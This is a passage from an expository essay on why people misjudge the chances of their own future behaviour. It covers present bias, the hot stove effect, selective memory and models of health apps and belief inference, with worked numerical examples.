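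The hard-easy effect could account for some of this, because each round of practice makes the test easier and people tend to underestimate their scores on easy tests. The effect fits Kornell and Bjork's results less well. Someone who anchors their forecast on the first test might underestimate a high score, but should still expect to score higher after four rounds of study than after one, and people's forecasts were barely higher for four rounds.

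People also overlook outside help when predicting their own behaviour. Dunning describes an experiment on household budgets in which people thought a service offering savings tips and monitoring would have almost no effect on whether they met their goals. Those randomly assigned to the service were about 11 percent more likely to meet them. Others, asked how much the service would help someone else, overestimated its effect a little, at 17 percent.

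Dunning's account can therefore explain errors in both directions. If people forecast only from their intentions, they will overestimate themselves when they miss obstacles, and underestimate themselves when they miss the habits, practice and help that would raise their chances. But the gym coupon result doesn't fit, because people there overestimated an outside influence. Perhaps this is because a payment is a reason to go, and people can easily picture themselves acting on a reason, whereas a habit works without one. No experiment here tests that distinction directly.

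### Low expectations that are about other people

People who make seemingly modest predictions are not always underestimating themselves. The runners in section one, for example, wrongly expected to finish below average because they overrated the others. Isabelle Engeler and Gerald Häubl surveyed the runners before a mountain race with distances of 10 to 78 kilometres, then compared each runner's predictions with their official time and the average time of the field (described in IESE's *Overconfident?*, 2021).

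Runners who wrongly expected to beat the average, by contrast, had mostly misjudged their own times. The researchers found further support for this difference when they reanalysed earlier studies, including one on trivia questions. A researcher who asked only whether runners expected to be above or below average would have counted the modest runners as doubting themselves.

### Depression

Psychologists have long debated depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see themselves more accurately. *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism*, a review, describes the claim that people with depression are more likely to be accurate when they judge their own performance on a new task without feedback. If this is right, depression would reduce overconfidence in such judgements.

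In two studies reported in *Depression, Realism, and the Overconfidence Effect*, Dunning and Story (1991) had depressed and nondepressed people predict their own future actions and events in their social lives. Both groups were too sure of their predictions, but the depressed people were more overconfident because they were wrong more often.

Depressed participants more often predicted events that rarely happen to anyone, and their optimistic predictions failed more often. Depression can lower a person's actual chance of going to a party or finishing coursework, as well as their estimate of that chance. If the actual chance falls further than the estimate, a person with a gloomy outlook is still overconfident.

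Later work has also weakened the original case for realism. Disabled World reports that Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tried to replicate the classic experiment, in which people judge how much control they have over an outcome. They studied 248 people recruited online and a group of students, and did not reproduce the effect. Even a successful replication would have been weak evidence about self-prediction, because judging control over something on a screen is very different from predicting one's own week.

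These findings don't rule out that depressed people sometimes underestimate what they could do, since Dunning and Story could not check how well people would have done at things they avoided.

### People who predict themselves about right

The payday borrowers in section one underestimated their chance of borrowing again by only 4 points on average. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman, 2022) found that this error came from the least experienced quarter of borrowers, while the other three quarters were right on average. Experts on payday lending and behavioural economics, surveyed for the study, had expected borrowers to be far more optimistic than they were.

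Borrowers may well learn about themselves, but this comparison can't establish that, because it is between different people, not the same people over time. Those with a long record of loans are by definition those who kept borrowing, and someone who nearly always borrows again can easily make an accurate forecast by saying "I'll probably borrow again."

Dunning also describes a study of children at a summer school on Mallorca, who predicted how many sweets they would give to other children and had the chance to give them a week later. Children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave many fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. Both groups accurately predicted how many their peers would give. Overestimating one's own generosity is evidently not universal, but one study at a summer school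 is not enough to show that culture explains the difference.

### What predicts the direction of the error?

Difficulty is the best-documented factor. In Moore and Healy's quizzes, people overestimated their scores on hard tasks and underestimated them on easy ones. For self-predictions, difficulty depends on how often the person will succeed, so even a physically easy task can be hard. Buying a daffodil is physically easy, for example, but 57% of the students didn't do it. Because difficulty in this sense is measured by the outcome, people can't easily use it to tell in advance which way they are wrong unless they know how often they, or people like them, have succeeded before.

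People can know beforehand how strong their intention is. In Poon and colleagues' telephone survey, people's intentions were far more closely related to their forecasts than to what they did. A strong intention therefore adds more to q than to p, and someone who feels very determined should suspect that their forecast is too high. By the same logic, someone with a weak intention might forecast too low, for instance about something they end up doing because a friend insists. Studies that ask only about worthwhile goals will rarely find such cases.

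Experience affects people's self-forecasts in different ways. Among payday borrowers, only the newest were too optimistic, yet bridge players kept overestimating themselves even though they could see their results, and older lawyers were no better calibrated than younger ones. In memory tasks, practice turned slight overconfidence into underconfidence. In each case, people adjusted their forecasts less than their records gave them reason to. As a result, people keep expecting to do better than usual when their performance is steady, and underestimate their next attempt when they are improving quickly.

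Delay gives people more time to forget, but being closer to the event did not explain why forecasts became more realistic in Acland and Levy's study. At both meetings, some forecasts concerned a week that was five weeks away. Among these, the forecasts made at the later meeting were lower by 0.78 visits, about the same drop as in the full set. People may have grown more realistic because the semester had begun to fill up. This suggests that a forecast made in a quiet week deserves more suspicion than one made in a busy week, even if both look equally far ahead.

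Mood is the weakest of the five guides to whether people will overestimate or underestimate themselves. It can change both what people expect to do and what they manage to do, and the direction of the error depends on which changes more. If someone who feels low gives themselves a 30% chance of getting to a class, that estimate could be too high or too low, so the low number alone is no reason to raise it.

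## How does a wrong probability lead to a wrong choice?

A badly wrong forecast can still lead to the right choice. Suppose finishing an evening class is worth 10 to someone, and the effort of trying is equivalent to losing 1. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of finishing is above a threshold of 10%. Someone whose true chance is 60% should sign up, and will do so whether they believe it is 20%, 60% or 95%. They choose wrongly only if they believe it is below 10%. A mistaken belief changes a choice like this only when the threshold lies between the believed chance q and the true chance p.

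### A chain of steps towards a goal

When a goal takes more than one attempt, as most do, the threshold depends on how far away the goal is and how patient the person is. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) works this out for a patient who uses a physiotherapy app to strengthen an injured shoulder. It models recovery as a chain of steps, the last of which brings the reward G. Each day the patient chooses whether to exercise. Exercising has a negative reward B and moves the patient one step forward with true chance p. Otherwise the patient stays in the same place. A patient who skips the exercises makes no progress and may give up for good. The patient plans with q instead of p, so p affects how quickly they recover but not whether they exercise.

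Take a patient who is one step from the goal, and call the value of exercising until they get there V₁. Today they pay B. With chance q they reach the goal and collect G. With chance 1 − q they are in the same position tomorrow, which is worth V₁ again but counts for only γ times as much, where γ is the discount factor:

V₁ = B + qG + γ(1 − q)V₁

Moving the V₁ terms to one side gives

V₁ = (qG + B) / z, where z = 1 − γ(1 − q)

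When the patient is two steps away, a success moves them to the position worth V₁ a day later. The same algebra gives V₂ = (B + γqV₁) / z. The value for each further step follows the same formula, with the previous step's value in place of V₁. The patient exercises if the value at their current step is higher than the value of quitting.

Shin and colleagues set γ = 0.6, G = 10 and B = −1, make quitting worth 0, and give the exercises a true chance of 0.6. Their underconfident patient believes 0.1 and their overconfident patient believes 0.9. These values are a calculation from their formula:

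| Steps from the goal | q = 0.1 | q = 0.6 (correct) | q = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00 | 6.58 | 8.51 |
| 2 | −2.17 | 1.80 | 3.83 |
| 3 | −2.46 | −0.46 | 1.13 |
| 4 | −2.49 | −1.54 | −0.41 |

A patient with the correct belief exercises within two steps of the goal, and the overconfident patient exercises within three. The underconfident patient never has a reason to exercise, because even one step away they expect only to break even.

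The same formula gives the lowest q at which exercising is worthwhile: 10% at one step, 38% at two and 69% at three. At four steps, exercising isn't worthwhile even if q is 100%. If the true q is 60%, a patient who believes it is 40% makes the same choices as one who knows the true value, because both values lie between 38% and 69%. A patient who believes it is 70% is only half as far off, but exercises at three steps, which they wouldn't do if they knew the true value.

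By the patient's own standards, underconfidence is the more harmful error here. The underconfident patient passes up something worth 6.58 at one step and 1.80 at two, while the overconfident patient takes on something worth −0.46 at three. Even that loss depends on the patient's impatience. With a true chance of 0.6, three steps take five attempts on average, so the patient puts in an average effort of 5 for a reward of 10. Anyone who thinks the patient discounts the future too heavily would consider this worthwhile, and would see the overconfidence as partly making up for the impatience.

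### Which change would get the patient to exercise?

The app in Shin and colleagues' model can influence the patient in four ways, and each effect lasts for a single decision. It can reduce the effort of starting, for example by helping the patient plan when to exercise. It can make quitting less attractive with a "streak" that the patient would lose. It can raise the discount factor with a message that contrasts a mobile shoulder with a stiff one. It can also raise q with graphs of the patient's progress.

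When the patient is far from the goal, the app does best by changing the effort required or the penalty for quitting, because raising confidence or patience has a limited effect. Even a perfectly patient person who is certain to succeed at every step gains nothing from a ten-step task that takes 10 units of effort and gives a reward of 10. Shin and colleagues found that, nearer the goal, the app should raise q for the underconfident patient and the discount factor for the overconfident one.

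With the numbers above, more patience would not help someone who believes the probability is 0.1, because they break even one step from the goal whatever their discount factor and expect a loss from further away. If the app made them certain of success, they would start three steps away. The overconfident patient already starts at three steps. Certainty would not get them to start at four, but perfect patience would get them to start at eight.

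So the app helps the overconfident patient with patience, because their confidence can hardly go any higher, and leaves the overconfidence uncorrected. Shin and colleagues also consider a far-sighted patient whose belief is exactly right. Near the goal, the app does best by raising that belief too, which makes the patient overconfident.

This follows from the reward the designers chose, which gives the app a point when the patient exercises and takes one away when they don't. None of the app's four interventions lowers q. More exercise always counts as better, so overconfidence cannot do harm in this model. All the patients are simulated. Shin and colleagues drew the other settings at random five times. The pattern held in four draws, and in the other everybody exercised without help.

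### When overconfidence does harm

Overconfidence harms people when it makes them turn down something that would have helped. Suppose success pays 10 and trying costs 1. A safeguard, such as a weekly appointment with a trainer, costs another 2 and raises the true chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8.

| | Chance without safeguard | Chance with safeguard | Value without | Value with | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
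| Truth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | Try with safeguard |
| Overconfident belief | 0.9 | 0.95 | 8 | 6.5 | Try without it |
| Underconfident belief | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −2 | Don't try |

The overconfident person declines the safeguard and gets 3 on average instead of a possible 5, while the underconfident person never tries and gets nothing.

The safeguard is worth buying only if it adds more than 20 percentage points to the chance of success. Someone who already puts their chance at 90% can't think it adds more than 10, so praising the safeguard won't persuade them unless they first lower their forecast. The underconfident person's low forecast leaves room for a larger gain. If they learned that the safeguard would raise their chance to 80%, they would buy it and try, even if they still thought they had no chance without it.

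Making the safeguard compulsory would also help only the overconfident person, who would dislike it but still expect to come out 6.5 ahead, and would gain 2. The underconfident person would still stay away. Even if the safeguard were free, they would expect only to break even. The pawnshop borrowers who turned down optional instalments may have been in the overconfident person's position.

A pep talk has the opposite problem. If it convinced everyone that they had a 90% chance without help, the underconfident person would make the attempt and gain 3, but someone who had judged their chances correctly would drop the safeguard and lose 2. Whether the talk helps on balance depends on how many of each kind of person are in the audience.

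Ankile and colleagues model another situation where overconfidence could do harm, which they call a cliff world. The short route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, and the safe route is longer. They compare this with choosing how hard to train after an injury, since an intense programme may speed up recovery but risks a new injury. Someone who overestimates how reliably their actions turn out as intended will see little danger in the short route. An app rewarded for every hard session would encourage them to take it.

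### One's own behaviour as a chance event

In the chain model, q is the patient's belief about whether exercise will work. The patient also has to predict whether they will exercise at all, and present bias gives one formula for the error in that prediction.

Suppose a session has an immediate cost c, which varies daily with tiredness and the weather, and a later benefit b. On the day, a person gives b only a fraction β of its full weight, so they go if c is below βb. Beforehand, they believe this fraction will be β̃, so they expect to go if c is below β̃b. A naive person's β̃ is higher than their β.

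Let β = 0.55, β̃ = 0.84 and b = 9.66, and let the cost be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. The two fractions are estimates from an experiment on gym attendance by Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. Then:

- The person goes if the cost is below 0.55 × 9.66 = 5.31, which gives a true chance of 5.31 / 12 = 44%.
- They expect to go if it is below 0.84 × 9.66 = 8.11, which gives a believed chance of 8.11 / 12 = 68%.

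On Sunday, the person wants to go on Wednesday if the cost turns out to be below the full benefit of 9.66, which happens 80.5% of the time. They expect their chance of actually going to be 13 percentage points lower than this, but it will be 36 points lower.

On Sunday, the person cannot choose what to do on Wednesday evening, so for Sunday's decisions Wednesday's behaviour is a transition probability like any other, and the person's estimate of it is off by 23 points. If the only choice on Wednesday is whether to go, β̃ does not affect it. The person compares the cost with βb and goes 44% of the time, whatever they had predicted. A naive self-prediction therefore leads to wrong choices in decisions that depend on later behaviour.

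One such decision is whether to book a place in Wednesday's class. The place is worth the average of benefit minus cost across all evenings, counting those on which the person doesn't go as zero. The person expects to go more often than they will, so they value the place at 3.79 when it is really worth 3.10. If the gym bills 3.50 afterwards whether or not they turn up, they will book and lose 0.40 on average. The error is modest because the sessions they wrongly expect to attend are the most unpleasant and therefore worth the least.

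A wrong probability can also lead someone to put off a task they should do now. Suppose a single task has the same benefit and would cost the person 3.40 today, while tomorrow's cost will be a new random draw between 0 and 12. Doing it today is worth 5.31 − 3.40 = 1.91. Waiting seems to be worth 0.55 × 3.79 = 2.08, so they wait. But waiting is actually worth only 0.55 × 3.10 = 1.71, which is less than doing it today. They overvalue waiting because the task will feel unpleasant tomorrow and they are more likely to skip it than they think.

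The formula can also represent underconfidence. If β̃ were 0.40, the person would forecast 32% and value the class at 2.49, so they would refuse a place at 2.80 even though it was worth 3.10 to them. If they did book, they would go as often as the naive person. They may therefore only need help to book, whereas the naive person books readily and then stays at home more often than planned.

Someone can forecast 68% without misjudging their present bias. A person who knows that their β is 0.55, but believes that the cost never rises above 7.86, will also forecast 68%. That person judges their self-control accurately but is too optimistic about how tired and busy they will be. *Why Do We Procrastinate?* describes an experiment that separates present bias from this kind of optimism.

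### Different errors, same behaviour

An observer who sees only what people do has even less information. Three invented patients face the same shoulder exercises as before, with a reward of 10, a cost of 1 and a true chance of 0.6. Ana is overconfident and very impatient, Ben has the correct belief and is moderately impatient, and Clara is underconfident and fairly patient.

| | Believed chance | Discount factor | Starts exercising | If certain of success | If perfectly patient |
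| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | 8 steps away |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 steps away | 3 steps away | 5 steps away |
| Clara | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 steps away | 5 steps away | 3 steps away |

Under Shin and colleagues' formula, all three start exercising only when they are two steps from the goal. Their behaviour looks the same, but Ana would respond far more to an increase in patience and Clara to an increase in confidence. Correcting their beliefs to the true 60% would make Clara start three steps from the goal but would not change when Ana starts.

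Ankile and colleagues draw this problem as a behaviour map, with the discount factor on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Each point represents a possible person, and its colour shows the behaviour they calculate for that person. Everyone in an area of one colour acts the same way, so an observer who knows only how someone acted can tell which area they are in, but not where in that area.

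The map can still show which trait to work on first. Ankile and colleagues found that when people chose between a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, such as the time saved by skipping exercise and a recovered ankle, their behaviour changed with the discount factor and hardly at all with confidence. In that task, a helper who knows nothing else about a new patient should first try to get them to value later rewards more. This advice doesn't apply to every task. In the cliff world, confidence does affect which route a person with a high discount factor chooses, and in the shoulder example both traits matter.

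Maps for different tasks can have the same basic layout even if their boundaries are in different places. Ankile and colleagues propose using this shared layout to apply advice from simple tasks to complicated ones. They have done this only with simulated people.

### Can behaviour reveal what people believe?

Several tasks might distinguish Ana, Ben and Clara even if one cannot. When a person is one step from the goal, exercising is worthwhile if qG is greater than the cost, regardless of the discount factor. With a cost of 1, Ana would attempt any one-step task with a reward above 1.11, while Ben would need a reward above 1.67 and Clara one above 2.50. One-step tasks with different rewards would therefore reveal their beliefs, and longer tasks would then reveal their patience.

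Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method that relies on this kind of variety. They assume that people choose sensibly given their beliefs, and search for the beliefs that would make the observed actions most sensible. With only one task, the search can produce a useless answer. For example, if a person is steering towards a target, the belief that every move leads straight to it would explain any move they made. Reddy and colleagues avoid this by observing people in several tasks with different goals, or by assuming that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth.

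Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine tasks, each with the flags in a different place. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. According to the method, they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then had a computer work out where each player was trying to go and fire whichever thrusters would get the craft there. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

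Nobody could check the inferred beliefs directly, so the better landings are the main evidence that the inference was roughly right. Unusually, the computer helped by making the game behave more as the players expected, rather than by trying to correct their beliefs. In the terms used here, it brought p up to q.

The method requires knowing what people want. A patient who believes the probability is 30% and finds exercise mildly unpleasant, with a disutility of 1, will accept the same one-step tasks as a patient who believes it is 60% and finds exercise twice as unpleasant. Reddy and colleagues report that learning the correct beliefs is usually too difficult when the rewards are unknown. This is a serious limit for exercise because helpers often don't know how much people dislike it, whereas the goal of a video game is shown on the screen.

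The reverse mistake is to infer what people want by assuming that their beliefs are correct. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated people crossing a grid on which 30% of moves went astray. They could stop at a nearby point for a small reward or continue past traps to a larger one. People who underestimated the risk continued. An observer who assumed they knew the true risk would overestimate how much they wanted the larger reward. Larger errors in belief led to larger errors in the inferred goals, but small errors in belief generally led to only small errors about goals.

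Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose asking people to choose between unfinished courses of action. Someone might prefer a chess position because they have just captured a queen, or because they think the capture will help them win. Marklund and Van Roy score each option by the rewards so far plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this recovers what the person wants even if the estimate is wrong. But the estimate is a single number for each position, so it doesn't show which belief about the future is mistaken.

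An observer can learn faster by knowing in advance what kind of mistake to look for. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, simulated a person who was underconfident about moving around a grid. Every move had a 10% chance of failing, but the person believed the chance was 55% for straight moves and 100% for diagonal ones, and so avoided diagonals. A machine suggested moves, which the person could accept or, for a small penalty, override. From the overrides, the machine inferred the person's beliefs in about ten steps. It then learned where the person would accept a diagonal move, and the pair did better than the person alone. The machine's task was easier because the researchers had programmed it to assume that the person overestimated the chance of failure. It only had to learn by how much, and how large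 the penalty for overriding was.

Correcting a forecast for the wrong bias can be worse than not correcting it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give formulas for several biases. In their formula for optimism, a person multiplies the true chance of each outcome by a factor that grows with how good the outcome is. In their formula for the illusion of control, the person raises each chance to a power, which makes likely outcomes seem even likelier. Both formulas then rescale the results to add up to 100%. With suitable settings, both biases turn a true 60% chance of success into a believed 69%. With the same settings and a true chance of 40%, the optimist believes 50% and the person with the illusion of control believes 31%. An observer who had seen only the 60% task could not tell which bias that person had, and might treat them as an optimist and lower their 31% forecast,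 which is already too low.

Chan and colleagues simulated observers inferring a biased person's goals from that person's behaviour. Observers who assumed the person was rational apart from random slips sometimes ended up with a worse estimate of the goals than observers who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess.

Several of the researchers behind the chain model later dropped wrong beliefs from it. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) assume that people know the true chance that their effort will bring progress, and leave mistaken beliefs to future work. People in the newer model can differ in how patient they are and how unpleasant they find the effort, and the AI helper can act only on those two traits. This keeps the model simple enough for the helper to learn about a person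 in a few attempts. The researchers also tested what happens when the chance of progress varies randomly from day to day, but this is different from people being consistently wrong about that chance.

A helper built on this assumption might not distinguish between Ana, Ben and Clara. It assumes that all three believe the exercises have a 60% chance of working, so a discount factor of 0.6 fits each of them, and it would try to make them more patient. That is the best available help for Ana, but making Clara perfectly patient would achieve no more than telling her the true chance. Asking each of them how likely the exercises are to work would distinguish the three, provided that they answer honestly.

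## Why does experience often fail to correct the error?

People who overestimate their chances of success usually try and get results they can learn from, but people who underestimate their chances may never try, and so never find out they were wrong.

Suppose someone thinks they have a 90% chance of getting up for an early swim whenever they plan one, but their true chance is 30%. They hold this belief about as firmly as if they had already planned ten swims and gone to nine (statisticians call this a beta prior). If they learn by Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, they add each new result to the imaginary ten. After 10 real attempts with 3 successes, their estimate is (9 + 3) / (10 + 10) = 60%. After 50 attempts with 15 successes, it is (9 + 15) / (10 + 50) = 40%.

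Someone else believes just as firmly that their chance is 10%, when it is really 60%. They plan a swim only if they think their chance is above 25%, so they never plan one and will still believe 10% in ten years. If a friend talked them into five attempts and three succeeded, their belief would rise to (1 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 27%, just high enough for them to continue on their own. But if they missed the next swim, their belief would fall to 25% and they would stop.

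The overconfident swimmer's belief at least moves in the right direction, though slowly. Fifty attempts take about a year for someone who plans a swim every week, but the same number of New Year's resolutions would take fifty years. The swimmer may also give up before the error is corrected. If they stop when their belief falls to 50%, after about 20 attempts, they get no more evidence and continue to overestimate their chance by 20 points. This does no further harm if a swim isn't worth planning at their true chance of 30%.

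### Learning only by trying

People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they correct estimates that are too high and keep those that are too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one. They offered it as a reason why people and organisations can look timid and resistant to change without being so by nature.

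Even someone who starts without a bias can become underconfident this way. Take a beginner whose true chance is 60% and who believes 50%, but only as firmly as if they had made two attempts. They too quit if their belief falls to 25%, which happens if they fail twice at the start, a 16% chance. A beginner who succeeds twice at the start will believe 75%, which is also wrong, but will keep trying and learn that it is too high. In Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, the bias also arises when people don't quit but merely try less often because they think their chances are poor.

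*Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) applies similar reasoning to willpower. In its model, a far-sighted "Planner" decides in advance how much freedom to leave a short-sighted "Doer". The Doer gives the benefit of exercise only a fraction of its full weight, and this fraction plays the same role as β in the gym formula. The Planner doesn't know the fraction and can learn it only by watching what the Doer does when free to choose.

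In an invented example, an exercise session brings a benefit of 9 and an immediate burden that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12. The Planner can commit to going every time, for instance by hiring a trainer who insists, which is worth 9 − 6 = 3 per session on average. If the Doer gives the benefit 90% of its weight, leaving the choice open is worth 3.34, because the Doer then skips mostly those evenings when the burden exceeds the benefit. If the Doer gives it only 50%, leaving the choice open is worth 2.53. Committing is therefore the better choice only for people with weak self-control.

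People with weak self-control see themselves skip sessions until they commit by hiring a trainer, which is the right choice for them. People with strong self-control may also commit, after an unlucky run of hard evenings. From then on the trainer makes them go every time, so they learn nothing more about their willpower. Ali proved that in this setting people cannot keep overestimating their self-control and committing too little, but they can keep underestimating it and committing too much forever.

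Milder commitments still let people learn how well they resist temptation. For example, someone who pays a deposit and gets money back for attending can still choose to stay at home. Patience also helps, because patient people will put up with more lapses to learn about their self-control.

### Blaming the circumstances

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) assumes that people never revise their opinion of their own ability. When results disappoint them, they blame something else, so even experienced people can remain overconfident in ways that affect their choices.

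Suppose a student's exam score is their ability plus the quality of the course, minus a penalty for studying too much or too little. The best amount of study is higher for a better course and equals the course's quality. Each unit of study above or below that amount lowers the score by half a point. The student's ability is 30 and the course quality is 40, so the best possible score is 70.

An overconfident student who puts their ability at 40 expects 80. When they get 70, they decide that the course is worse than they thought, and study less. That lowers their next score, and they blame the course again. Their beliefs settle only when their scores match their expectations:

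| Student | Believed ability (true: 30) | Believed course quality (true: 40) | Expected score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 30 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Overconfident | 40 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Underconfident | 20 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The overconfident student ends up 10 points below what they could have scored. The underconfident student does better than expected on the first exam, attributes this to the course, and studies somewhat more than is useful. The excess study lowers their score, which makes them think less highly of the course, so they lose only 3.3 points. If each unit of misjudged study lowered the score by 0.75 of a point instead of half a point, the overconfident student would lose 30 points and the underconfident student 4.3. Heidhues and colleagues proved that, in a model of this form, an underconfident person's loss can never exceed the size of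 their error about their ability, but an overconfident person's loss can be any multiple of it.

By the end, both students predict their scores correctly because their two errors cancel out, as they did for the surgery patient in section one.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information sometimes made their beliefs worse. A doctoral project described in FernUni's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* also found that overconfidence about ability can lead people to misjudge how much effort helps, and so to put in the wrong amount.

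The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what people are willing to doubt and what they get to see:

| Model | What people learn about | When they see results | Error that lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denrell and March | How good an option is | When they choose it | Underestimates |
| Ali | Their own self-control | When they leave themselves a choice | Underestimates |
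| Heidhues and colleagues | Their circumstances, never their own ability | Every time | Both, but overestimates do more harm |

The underconfident student loses little because they sit every exam. If they had dropped the course, they would not have learned that they had underestimated themselves, and nothing would have limited their losses. The overconfident student's error persists only if they can blame something other than themselves. It is easy to blame a course or a training partner, but harder for a swimmer who simply stayed in bed to find an excuse.

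An overconfident person can also quit too early. Heidhues and colleagues show that growing pessimism about the circumstances can lead people to abandon a task that is worth continuing and start a new one. Such a person might join one gym after another and find fault with each.

*Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) showed that errors can last even if nobody quits and everyone is open to revising their opinion of themselves. Confident people put in more effort. If effort reliably improves results, people lose their overconfidence faster than their underconfidence, so they are underconfident on average. If people believe that effort exposes them more to chance, they end up overconfident on average.

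### Remembering the visits and forgetting the rest

The gym members studied by Sial and colleagues had plenty of experience, with an average membership of 1,001 days. They had gone to the gym on 23% of recent days but remembered going on 32%. Slightly over a third were right to within 5 percentage points, and 90% of the others overestimated.

Sial and colleagues estimate that people were at least 19 percentage points more likely to remember a day on which they went to the gym than a day on which they didn't. Wishful thinking may be part of the reason, but the gap could also arise without it, because a gym visit is usually more of an event than a day without one. By the same logic, someone trying to give up smoking might remember their lapses better than their smoke-free days and underestimate themselves as a result, though the gym data can't test this.

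Suppose a person goes on 30 days out of 100, and remembers all 30 visits but only half of the 70 days without one. They then remember going on 30 of 65 days, or 46%. More experience won't help, because the next 100 days will leave the same mixture of memories. The overconfident swimmer would have the same problem. If they had forgotten half of their failures, then after 15 successes in 50 attempts they would estimate their chance of success at 56% instead of 40%.

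The error lasts only if people don't realise how selectively they forget. Someone who knew that they never forgot a visit would infer that they stayed at home on all 35 forgotten days, and would get the correct 30%. If they instead assume that the forgotten days were like the remembered ones, they will get 46% and have no memory that contradicts it.

Selective memory probably explains only part of the overconfidence. Gym members who were not paid to attend predicted that they would go on 41% of days but went on 26%, a 15-point overestimate, while members overestimated their past attendance by only 9 points on average. Overconfidence can also distort memory, because people who think of themselves as regular gym-goers will fill gaps in their memory with visits. Showing members a graph of their past attendance did not, by itself, change their forecasts.

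Members who made larger memory errors were also less aware of their present bias. Sial and colleagues estimate that members with above-median memory errors were aware of about 25% of their present bias, compared with about 50% for the rest, although the two groups were equally present-biased.

People may also forget news because they don't like it. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024), in *Motivated Procrastination*, analysed data from 367 people recruited from student subject pools in Munich and Berlin for three online sessions, two weeks apart. By the end of the last session, everyone had to transcribe between 48 and 120 sequences of numbers into letters, which most found unpleasant. They didn't know how many they would have to transcribe, but in the first session they got a hint about whether their workload was heavy or light.

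Two weeks later, the researchers reminded some participants of the hint and asked everyone for the probability that their workload was in the lighter half. Among people who had received a bad hint, the average answer was 41% with a reminder and 51% without one. Among people who had received a good hint, the reminder made almost no difference. The effect of bad hints had therefore faded much more than the effect of good ones. Ordinary forgetting would not obviously produce this pattern, and the researchers found no such asymmetry in a task about coloured dots, where participants had no reason to prefer either answer.

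The researchers then offered everyone an unexpected chance to do up to 40 sequences straight away. They estimate that each additional 10 points of optimism made people do 2.3 fewer sequences, compared with an average of about 30. These beliefs were about the size of the task, not self-control, but someone who underestimates a task can easily overestimate their chance of finishing it on time.

### Do people discount bad news?

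Researchers disagree about whether people also discount bad news about themselves when they first hear it. The usual evidence that they do comes from *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) and a separate experiment by Eil and Rao. In both, people changed their beliefs less after bad news than after good news, according to a summary in *An Unlucky Feeling* (Grossman and Owens, 2010).

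Grossman and Owens found that people reacted about equally to good and bad news about their performance. Participants took a ten-question logic quiz, estimated their score, and then received a slip showing the score plus a random number between −2 and 2. They overestimated their scores by 1.14 questions before seeing the slip and by 0.67 afterwards. They reacted slightly more to the slip than Bayes' rule warranted, but their estimates stayed too high because they had started too high. Someone who expects a 7 and reads a 5 can reasonably suspect that the random number was negative.

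Before a second, very similar quiz, participants overestimated their scores almost as much as they had before the first. What they learned about the first quiz had apparently changed their opinion of that score but not of their ability.

The results may conflict because the tasks differed. Mobius and colleagues, like Eil and Rao, asked people how they ranked against others, while Grossman and Owens asked about their own scores. The FernUni project found that people are more likely to update optimistically when they won't learn the truth soon and when the matter is important to their self-image. The timing of the question may matter too. In the transcription experiment, people who had just been reminded of their hint underweighted good and bad hints about equally. Among people who had gone two weeks without a reminder, bad hints had lost more of their influence than good ones. An experiment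 that ends a few minutes after the news would not detect this.

Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann found more encouraging evidence about self-control. They asked people to predict how much work they would do on two later dates. People were naive about their present bias at first, but after the first date they adjusted their predictions as Bayes' rule requires, even when the second date involved a different task. However, they had underestimated how much they would learn. This could keep underconfident people from trying, because people who expect to fail have less reason to try if they also expect to learn little from the attempt.

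How sure people are also affects how much they learn. In *Confidence Regulates Feedback Processing During Human Probabilistic Learning*, Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues had participants learn by trial and error which mouse button went with which picture. Those who felt surer of their answers changed their minds less after surprising negative feedback and were less willing to pay for more feedback. This saves effort when the person is right. In the swimming example, greater confidence would be like treating the 90% belief as worth fifty observations instead of ten, so 3 successes in 10 attempts would lower it only to 80%.

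### Doing well without noticing

Avoidance can't explain underconfidence in people who try and do well. Katyal, Huys and colleagues studied such people in *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence* (2025), which reports two online experiments with 230 and 278 participants. Participants judged which of two kinds of berry there were more of, or picked out a fruit they had seen before. After each answer they said how sure they were, and after each block of questions they estimated their overall performance. The difficulty adjusted automatically so that everyone got about 71% right, which avoids a problem with Dunning and Story's study of depression, in which depressed people's predictions also came true less often.

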